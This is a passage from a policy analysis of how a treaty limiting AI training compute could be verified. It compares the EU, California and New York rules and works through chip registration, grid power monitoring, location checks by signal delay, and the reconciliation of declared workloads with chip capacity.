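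The EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, while California's law also counts integer operations. *Estimation*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI compiles its database of models, already records integer operations for some older systems. A treaty should count both, since otherwise a developer could reduce its total by switching to an integer format.

The standards differ more on whether to count recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission exclude it because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Counting it would also penalise a state whose chips have less memory, perhaps because of export controls. Casper and colleagues want to count all the compute a developer uses and regard the exclusion as a loophole.

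For a treaty, the stronger reason to include recomputation is that outsiders can't easily distinguish it from other computation. Every operation uses electricity and chip time, and only someone who knows the training code can tell which operations were repeats. Verifying a limit on model FLOP therefore requires more access to the prover's secrets than verifying a limit on hardware FLOP.

### Experiments and synthetic data

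Developers try out ideas in smaller runs before the main one and abandon some versions of a model partway through training. The Frontier Model Forum does not count these discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly contain anything from them. The Commission similarly excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". One practical reason to exclude this compute is that one experiment may inform five later models, and a regulator would otherwise have to divide its compute among them.

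Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions would let developers leave much of their work unreported. Between rival states, a prover could describe a forbidden run as an experiment and later decide to keep the result. A treaty could leave experiments out of a model's compute total and still require the prover to declare them.

Synthetic data is training material generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Generating it takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. Even if the developer keeps only the best tenth, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, because the developer had to produce the rejected text to select the rest. Adding this to the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the example run brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the European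 threshold.

The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data before training. Casper and colleagues would close a similar loophole in their second principle by counting anything the developer had released in, say, the previous six months.

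Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because other developers could train on the same data and an auditor can't reliably tell from a dataset whether a model wrote it, or which one. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

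Leaving later training out of a compute count used to make little difference. Pre-training, the main run, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, they estimate that later training took about 20 per cent of the total.

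The 6ND formula still works for fine-tuning if the developer updates all the parameters. Frozen parameters take 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the chips don't calculate gradients for them. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count. If the model writes ten answers and trains on one, counting only the training tokens leaves out most of the computation.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, shows how large the omission can be. It learned by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, more than 500 times the 10¹¹ needed to train on that move. They would count all of the search compute, because the search depended on the current state of the model and its results would have been much less useful for training a different model.

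To limit paperwork, they would also excuse developers from detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. This allowance matters near the threshold, because a developer that tracked 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have left out just under 20 per cent of the true total and used about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

When a smaller "student" model is distilled from a larger "teacher", the student's total could include the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues think it should. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which it was partly distilled. They approved of the Commission's draft guidelines on this point, but the final version excludes the compute used to train teachers. It still counts the compute a teacher uses to generate private training data.

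The exclusion makes some sense within a single jurisdiction, where a large teacher is already subject to the rules. If a teacher's compute counted toward every student's total, a small project that used 10²² FLOP to learn from a 10²⁶ FLOP model would exceed any current threshold. But under the exclusion, a state that has secretly trained a large teacher could declare each student as a small, lawful run. A treaty could deal with this by requiring the prover to name every teacher and show that it was declared or publicly available, without adding its compute to the student's total.

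### Merged models and the closing date

Developers sometimes combine several trained models or start a new one from existing parameters. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights that go into the result. Under that rule, a model that combines ten others, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, would count as 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer uses the ten as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, arguing that combining models mostly preserves abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way.

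Who does the later work can also matter. The Commission treats everything a company does to its own model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification is significant, meaning that it used more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Two states could not safely copy that distinction, because a government could divide one project among several companies. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, and a treaty could go further by counting everyone in a state as one developer.

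A count also needs an end date, which is hard to set when developers keep updating models after release. The Commission wants companies to estimate the total before pre-training begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A company that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. But recital 111 defines the count by activities "prior to deployment", so it is unclear how much training after release should be included.

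The Frontier Model Forum proposes that companies report only the best version of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. This saves work, but a rival may care about the versions in between. A running total of compute for each set of weights would suit a treaty better than a closing date. With a running total, though, ordinary updates would eventually push some old models over the limit, so the parties would have to decide in advance whether to exempt them.

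### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Detail on counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Extensive, in non-binding guidelines |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force since January 2026 | Includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Little |
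| Frontier Model Forum method | None | Voluntary | A short list of recommendations |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, have them withdrawn from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission will follow its own guidelines when enforcing the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

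The guidelines define training compute in two ways. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, and for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it uses the broader cumulative count. The example model, with its private synthetic data, therefore has an official total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the narrower definition and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the broader one.

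Erben and colleagues recommended raising the 10²⁵ threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

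California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It imposes heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute counts later training along with the original run, but it provides no formula, margin of error or rule on recomputation. A developer whose run takes 9 × 10²⁵ model FLOP and 1.2 × 10²⁶ hardware FLOP would have to decide for itself which total to compare with the threshold.

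The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. This version required a model to meet both thresholds, whereas Casper and colleagues would apply the rules if it met either. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a small model could fall under the law without counting the compute used to train the frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

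### One project under three standards

To see how far the conventions diverge, suppose the developer of the example model also recomputed every forward pass, generated the private synthetic data described above, abandoned one version partway through, and distilled from its own larger teacher model. The amounts below are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Activity | Amount | Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
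|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, in model FLOP | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Recomputation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Abandoned version | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **36** | **11** | **9** | **36** |

The totals range from 9 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP even with honest reporting and no measurement error. The Frontier Model Forum has no explicit rule on synthetic data or teacher models, and the zeros follow Casper and colleagues, who read its method as covering only the training of the model itself. The teacher's compute accounts for most of the range. If the two states agreed only on how to treat distillation, the remaining totals would still range from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on both sides of a 10²⁵ limit.

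### Why rivals cannot rely on these rules

The European and American rules rely on developers to report their own totals. The Commission lets a company choose its method and accepts any estimate that is, in the company's "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. This margin is reasonable for a regulator that can ask further questions and looks at other evidence of a model's abilities, but a rival state would have to accept that the prover could exceed the limit by a sixth and attribute the excess to estimation error.

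Several of the exclusions also depend on purpose. The same computation may count if it improved the model, but not if it was a diagnostic test or taught the engineers something. An outsider with enough access can establish what the chips did, but not what the engineers intended. A treaty should therefore have as few exclusions as possible, and define them by features of the computation that a verifier can observe.

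Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a company's model-based and hardware-based totals, and treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. They acknowledge that this would not expose deliberate fraud, because the company supplies the inputs to both formulas. Suppose a company trains the 150-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 12.6 million chip-hours at 40 per cent MFU. It reports its chip-hours accurately, but declares only 10 trillion tokens and an MFU of 20 per cent. Both formulas give 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the false MFU is still within the normal range.

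A domestic regulator can ask the company that rented out the chips. Erben and colleagues note that this helps less when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, and that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The problem is worse between rival states, because the cloud company, the developer and the national regulator may all answer to the government that is cheating. The threat of losing European customers also means little to a government that trains a model for its own armed forces, and the AI Act does not apply to purely military systems.

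An outside measurement would remove some of this dependence. In *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, a single researcher estimated the FLOP of small training workloads on two older Nvidia chips without seeing the code. The typical error was 10.4 per cent on ordinary workloads and about 25 per cent on workloads the researcher designed to mislead the estimator. The estimator undercounted the worst of these by 41 per cent, an error that would make a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP look like one of 8.9 × 10²⁴.

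A treaty could make verification easier by setting its limit in hardware FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals less about the model. The limit would have to be higher to allow for recomputation. Training a dense model with 10²⁵ model FLOP takes 1.33 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP if every forward pass is repeated. If the limit were set at that higher figure, a developer that avoided recomputation could train a model with a third more compute than the negotiators intended. That excess is known and bounded, whereas a limit in model FLOP would make the verifier rely on the prover's account of which operations were repeats.

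## Finding and registering the chips

To check a limit set in hardware FLOP, a verifier starts from the number of chips and how long they ran, so the total leaves out any chip the verifier doesn't know about. Compute accounting therefore needs a nearly complete inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart would build it mainly by tracking chips from the factory, because they expect that to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The chips come from a few factories but can end up in almost any large building.

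### From the factory to the register

An AI chip combines parts from several companies. A foundry prints processors on a silicon wafer and cuts it into dies. A memory maker supplies stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and a server maker installs the finished chips, often eight to a machine. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would place monitors at every stage and halt production at any plant they could not monitor.

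With records from each stage, a verifier can check one company's figures against another's. Suppose each chip needs one die and five memory stacks. A packaging plant reports a million finished chips, but the memory makers recorded sending it 5.5 million stacks. The extra 500,000 stacks would be enough for 100,000 more chips, so the plant has to show that they were defective, stored or sent elsewhere. The count should also include stockpiled parts. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before American export controls took effect.

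Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. MIRI's draft cites the precedent of Taiwan admitting IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

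Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move. The register should also name each chip's owner, so that the verifier can treat scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster.

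### Broken chips and physical counts

A prover could take working chips off the register by reporting them broken. Rahman cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 17,000 failures a year. Many failures don't ruin a chip, but a prover that falsely wrote off even a third as many chips could build a secret cluster of 5,000. MIRI's draft therefore treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have watched it being destroyed and issued a certificate. It also bans reselling parts without permission.

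Inspectors need to check the register against the chips on site, and the chips against the register. To find missing chips, they pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. To find unregistered chips, they pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register. If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

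Inspectors can miscount chips if the prover moves them between sites ahead of an inspection. Short notice makes this harder, as do simultaneous counts at several sites and the security cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, so inspectors would want each chip to prove its identity with a secret key.

### Where to set the threshold

A register of every chip would include ordinary people's graphics cards, so a treaty has to exempt small groups of chips. MIRI's draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents. *Article II*, If Anyone Builds It's online text of the draft's definitions, defines one H100-equivalent as 990 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or any combination of speed and bit length with the same product.

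At 50 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where its ban begins. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident.

Rahman found a weakness in this rule. Chips with a lot of memory for their speed make it easier to cheat by spreading a run over many small sites, because each site usually has to hold a full copy of the model. Rahman proposed that states also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI adopted the change in April, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The original rule doesn't cover any of the clusters below.

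| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Memory | Caught by the memory limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Nvidia A100s | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | Yes |
| 26 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 15.8 | 3,328 GB | Yes |
| 16 Nvidia GH200s | 16 | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 16 Nvidia H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | No |
| 17 Google TPU v6es | 15.8 | 544 GB | No |

Rahman estimates that the memory limit cuts the largest model an unregistered site can train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A cheat would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50 per cent more. Without the limit, the hardware for that run would cost $31 million, so a government could afford it either way. The limit helps mainly because extra sites need more deliveries and technicians, any of which could expose the project.

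Rahman expects little burden on anyone else, because a server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. This argument is less convincing for newer machines. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) rates one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips at about 18 H100-equivalents. A university department that bought one of these servers would have to register it, and might have to move it to a monitored data centre and use it remotely.

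The right threshold depends on the treaty's limit on training. Under the draft's assumptions, 1,600 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. If the treaty's limit were 10²⁶, a registration threshold of 160 chips would force a cheat to run at least ten unregistered sites, and a threshold of 16 at least a hundred. The lower threshold is better only if the verifier can enforce it, and the draft says clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. Its main text gives states 120 days to register everything above the threshold, but a timetable in the appendix schedules clusters of 16 chips for the second year. For a treaty with a limit near 10²⁶, a threshold of 100 chips or more seems easier to justify than one of 16.

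### Checking location by signal delay

Between inspections, a verifier could check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal, t is the round-trip time and p is the shortest time the chip needs to sign its answer. A verifier who isn't sure of p can set it to zero, which only makes the limit looser.

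If a signal's round trip to a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to that limit. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed, which gives a limit of 1,000 km. Against a hostile state the verifier should use the larger figure, because the state could use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The chip will usually be much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

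If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The prover can make a chip seem more distant by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. However, someone who extracts the chip's key can put the key in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem.

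This method is better suited to export controls than to a treaty. It can show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in China, but a treaty verifier wants to know whether a chip in China is still in its declared building. A server close to the site would help, since a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds limits the distance to 15 km. One advantage of the method's coarseness is that a state could show roughly where its chips are without revealing the exact sites.

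### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Rahman wrote in May that location checks of this kind did not exist on current hardware, and that manufacturers could add them to existing chips only if the chips already had suitable firmware. Nvidia may be closer to offering such checks than that suggests. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

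Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already track processors for US government audits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. That may expose a customer who resells chips, but a government that controls the machines could switch the software off or tamper with it.

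The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips exported from the United States. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a way of verifying that exported chips have not gone to prohibited countries. Signal-delay checks are one option, but the department could accept inspections or company statements instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a company could return missing chips before the auditors arrive.

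The bill is not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Faisal describes this as the last approval it needed. By 8 December the House text of the defence bill included it, and Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

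The Act would give the United States a partial list of chips abroad and experience with tracking them. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips made in China, which the two governments would most want to count under a treaty. China would also be unlikely to rely on software that an American company controls.

### Searching for undeclared sites

According to MIRI's draft, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but it is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 are. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have large buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Parshall puts the lower limit for easy detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts. The smallest cluster that Baker and colleagues count as a large use of compute, 5,000 H100s, draws about 8 megawatts with cooling,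 so it could fall just below that limit.

Power lines provide another clue. A government could bury them, but satellites would probably see the digging. It could also hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. To rule this out, the draft suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter.

Purchase records can expose sites too small to see from above. The verifier could ask chip and server makers for several years of sales records and trace a sample of deliveries to their present locations. Rahman estimates that a secret run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, spread over 625 small sites, would need about $441 million of hardware. A private company in a market economy would struggle to hide that much spending, but a government could put it in a classified budget.

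### What the electricity grid could reveal

Parshall's study, published in November 2026, examines whether grid monitoring could find even the smallest clusters covered by MIRI's draft. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or 26 with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. Unlike most businesses, such a cluster runs day and night. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had demand that steady, so a cluster with its own electricity meter would stand out.

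Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of the network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the customer must use at least five times as much power as the chips, since a smaller one would show a suspicious jump. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips, too many to search in full, so Parshall calculates how many random inspections would find at least one hidden cluster. If m of N possible sites contain chips and inspectors visit k of them, the probability is approximately

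1 − (1 − k/N)^m

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 131 sites with 16 chips each. Inspectors who visited 2,649 sites a year, or 5,298 over the two years, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The table gives the results for three sizes of run and for Parshall's worst case, in which small clusters are hidden inside much larger customers.

| Secret run | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections per year | Worst case |
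|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are manageable. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. The memory limit helps by raising the number of sites for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from 131 to 298, which reduces the inspections needed to 1,172 a year.

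A cheater could use fewer, larger sites, but would have fewer places to hide them. A 10²⁷ FLOP run at a single site would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that load, and inspectors could visit them all.

Parshall's numbers depend on several favourable assumptions. The study assumes that every inspection finds the chips if they are there; if inspectors missed them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. It covers only the United States and leaves out sites that generate power off the grid. Above all, it assumes that nobody has falsified the meter readings, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private violator on its own territory. Under a treaty, the government under suspicion may control the utility, the meters and access to military bases. The verifier would then need its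 own sealed meters on local power lines, and the United States alone has about 200,000 of these lines.

### Old stock, smuggled chips and Chinese production

The largest uncertainty at the start of a treaty would be chips sold before the register existed. If the verifier accounted for 99 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, the missing 1 per cent would be enough for forty clusters of 5,000 chips each. Sales records would be the best starting point, but they show only the first buyer, who may no longer have the chip.

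Smuggled chips are harder to trace because the people who hold them have reason to avoid their own government as well as foreign inspectors. MIRI's draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 20 to 200 clusters of 5,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The draft suggests that governments offer to buy unregistered chips or to give their owners cheap electricity in a monitored data centre. These offers might persuade private holders to come forward, but they would not uncover chips that a government is hiding.

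Chinese production is a different problem because it adds new chips every year. By Rahman's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is still generally thought to have better software and networking than the Ascend chips, but a state could train large models on either. If China made a million 910Cs in a year, a verifier whose estimate was 10 per cent too low would miss the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s.

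A verifier can check the total number of chips made by TSMC by comparing records from companies in several countries. If China makes the dies, memory and packages at home, all the records come from the state under inspection, and the companies can agree on a false total. Inspectors would then need regular access to Chinese plants, just as China would want access to the suppliers of American companies. The old and smuggled chips will gradually wear out, but without inspections of Chinese plants, the number of uncounted Chinese-made chips could keep growing.

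## Reconciling declared work with available capacity

Once a verifier knows how many chips a state has, it can work out how much computing they could do in a given period. Compute accounting compares that capacity with the work the state has declared:

remainder = capacity used − capacity explained by verified work

If the capacity left after subtracting declared work is too small for a forbidden run, the registered chips cannot have carried one out. Cankaya and colleagues rely on this reasoning for their fingerprinting device. Scher and Thiergart warn that the argument is hard to make with most methods of identifying what chips are doing.

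Capacity is easier to measure than declared work, at least in chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the unit that supplies each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. But the prover declares its work in FLOP, and no instrument measures how many operations a chip performs in an hour. Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work and the code. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to reconcile chip-hours with FLOP, all of which require the verifier to confirm separately that the declared work took place.

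### Option A: assume efficient execution

The verifier counts the active chip-hours and assumes that the prover ran its declared work efficiently:

explained chip-hours = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

The assumed MFU (the share of the chips' peak rate that goes into useful operations) has to be high. If it were too low, the declared work would appear to take more chip-hours than it did, and the prover could use the difference secretly.

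Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s runs for 90 days, providing 21.6 million chip-hours. The prover declares the run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the earlier example. At an assumed MFU of 50 per cent, each chip-hour yields 1.78 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the declared run accounts for 5.06 million chip-hours. The real MFU was 40 per cent, and the run used 6.32 million. Even though the prover is honest, about 1.3 million of the chip-hours the run used are therefore unaccounted for, or 6 per cent of the cluster's capacity.

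Lowering the assumed MFU would help this prover, but it would also help a cheat whose training runs more efficiently. If the cheat's real MFU were 55 per cent, the run would take 4.60 million chip-hours but account for 5.06 million. The difference is enough for 9 × 10²³ FLOP of hidden training.

Baker and colleagues would set the figure at the best MFU achievable in practice and help the prover reach it. They think this help would give away little, since training runs commonly achieve about 50 per cent already. It would still transfer technology to a rival, which a government that restricts chip exports might not welcome.

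A fairer method might be to time the prover's own code. Cankaya outlines a form of resource accounting in which the verifier re-executes declared work to estimate how heavily it loads the chips, then compares this estimate with the output the cluster produced. An honest prover could then get credit for all 6.32 million chip-hours. But a dishonest prover could declare code slowed by unnecessary instructions and run a faster version, so the verifier would have to inspect the code for padding. Baker and colleagues suggest that provers may need to submit two versions of the code, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the original speed. The verifier could then check that their outputs agree.

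The verifier also needs to check the peak rate, because a manufacturer that colludes with the prover could understate it. Every declared run would then appear to need more chip-hours than it did. The verifier could test the chips against known ones, or take samples apart and scan them.

Inference is harder to fit into this method than training. A service that must answer quickly often sacrifices throughput. If its real utilisation were 10 per cent and the verifier assumed 50 per cent, four-fifths of its chip-hours would be left unexplained. The verifier therefore needs a separate utilisation assumption for each type of work.

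### Option B: estimate operations from energy

Instead of assuming an efficiency, the verifier can estimate the total number of hardware operations from the electricity the chips used:

total hardware FLOP = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

explained hardware FLOP = declared model FLOP × (HFU / MFU)

The ratio of HFU to MFU allows for recomputation, the operations that chips repeat to save memory. The strictest ratio, 1, allows none. If the example run recomputed every forward pass, it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP, and the honest prover could not explain a quarter of them at a ratio of 1. A ratio of 4/3 would cover them all, but a prover that avoided recomputation could then hide 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

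The treaty could ban recomputation, but this would make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference normally involves no recomputation. For training, a verifier shouldn't demand both the highest MFU and no recomputation, because the fastest setup often uses recomputation.

Converting joules into operations is the larger problem. The rate depends on the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and even the values the chip multiplies. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might model the rate closely for a given workload, but may be left with several possible totals, such as one if the chips were training and another if they were doing inference. In their example, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. A prover could run B on the first server and A on the second, for 400 operations,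 but claim the reverse, for 200, and so hide half its work. To prevent this, the verifier would have to require provers to assign each job to the server that does it more efficiently.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives a less hopeful estimate. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. The study calculates the largest hidden computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's peak capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. The hidden work must fit within both the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work needed and the chip time the declared work left free.

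The fraction was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The 1.16 is an upper bound, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. With the tightest restrictions, which included re-executing the declared work under observed operating conditions, the bound fell to 0.059. The same fraction for the 10,000 H100s would be 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days.

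These measurements came from single chips' own energy counters, which a treaty verifier could not trust. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's electricity use, but the verifier then has to subtract what cooling and other equipment use. Measuring each chip precisely may require thousands of sensors, one between each chip and its power supply.

### Option C: match physical signatures

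The verifier can also avoid converting between FLOP and chip-hours:

explained chip-hours = chip-hours whose physical signature matches a verified workload

A signature is a pattern over time in the power a chip draws or the data it exchanges. The verifier has to know what signature the declared work should produce, either by running the work on its own secure cluster or by modelling it. If the verifier runs the work, its chips must behave like the prover's, and a hidden modification to either set of chips could make the comparison unreliable.

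Honest provers fail this test when the set of reference signatures is incomplete. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a trial on one H200 in which a monitor with no reference for idling was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. When the references came from a single day, the check flagged on average 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

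Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether a cheat could compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. However, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that the most effective way of hiding training from a power meter needed 93 per cent more compute, so a secret run hidden this way would need almost twice the remainder. Signatures could also support the MFU assumed in option A, since a new method that made the declared work more efficient might change its signature.

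### How large a remainder is safe

Suppose the verifier accepts 10 per cent of chip-hours as unexplained. On the 10,000-chip cluster, that is 2.16 million chip-hours, enough for 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 per cent MFU. On a cluster ten times larger, the same percentage allows 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times a limit of 10²⁵. Because the limit is fixed, the acceptable percentage has to shrink as the number of chips grows.

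| H100s | FLOP possible with 10% unexplained, 90 days | Remainder that allows 10²⁵ FLOP, 90 days | Remainder that allows 10²⁵ FLOP, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6% | 0.64% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.26% | 0.064% |

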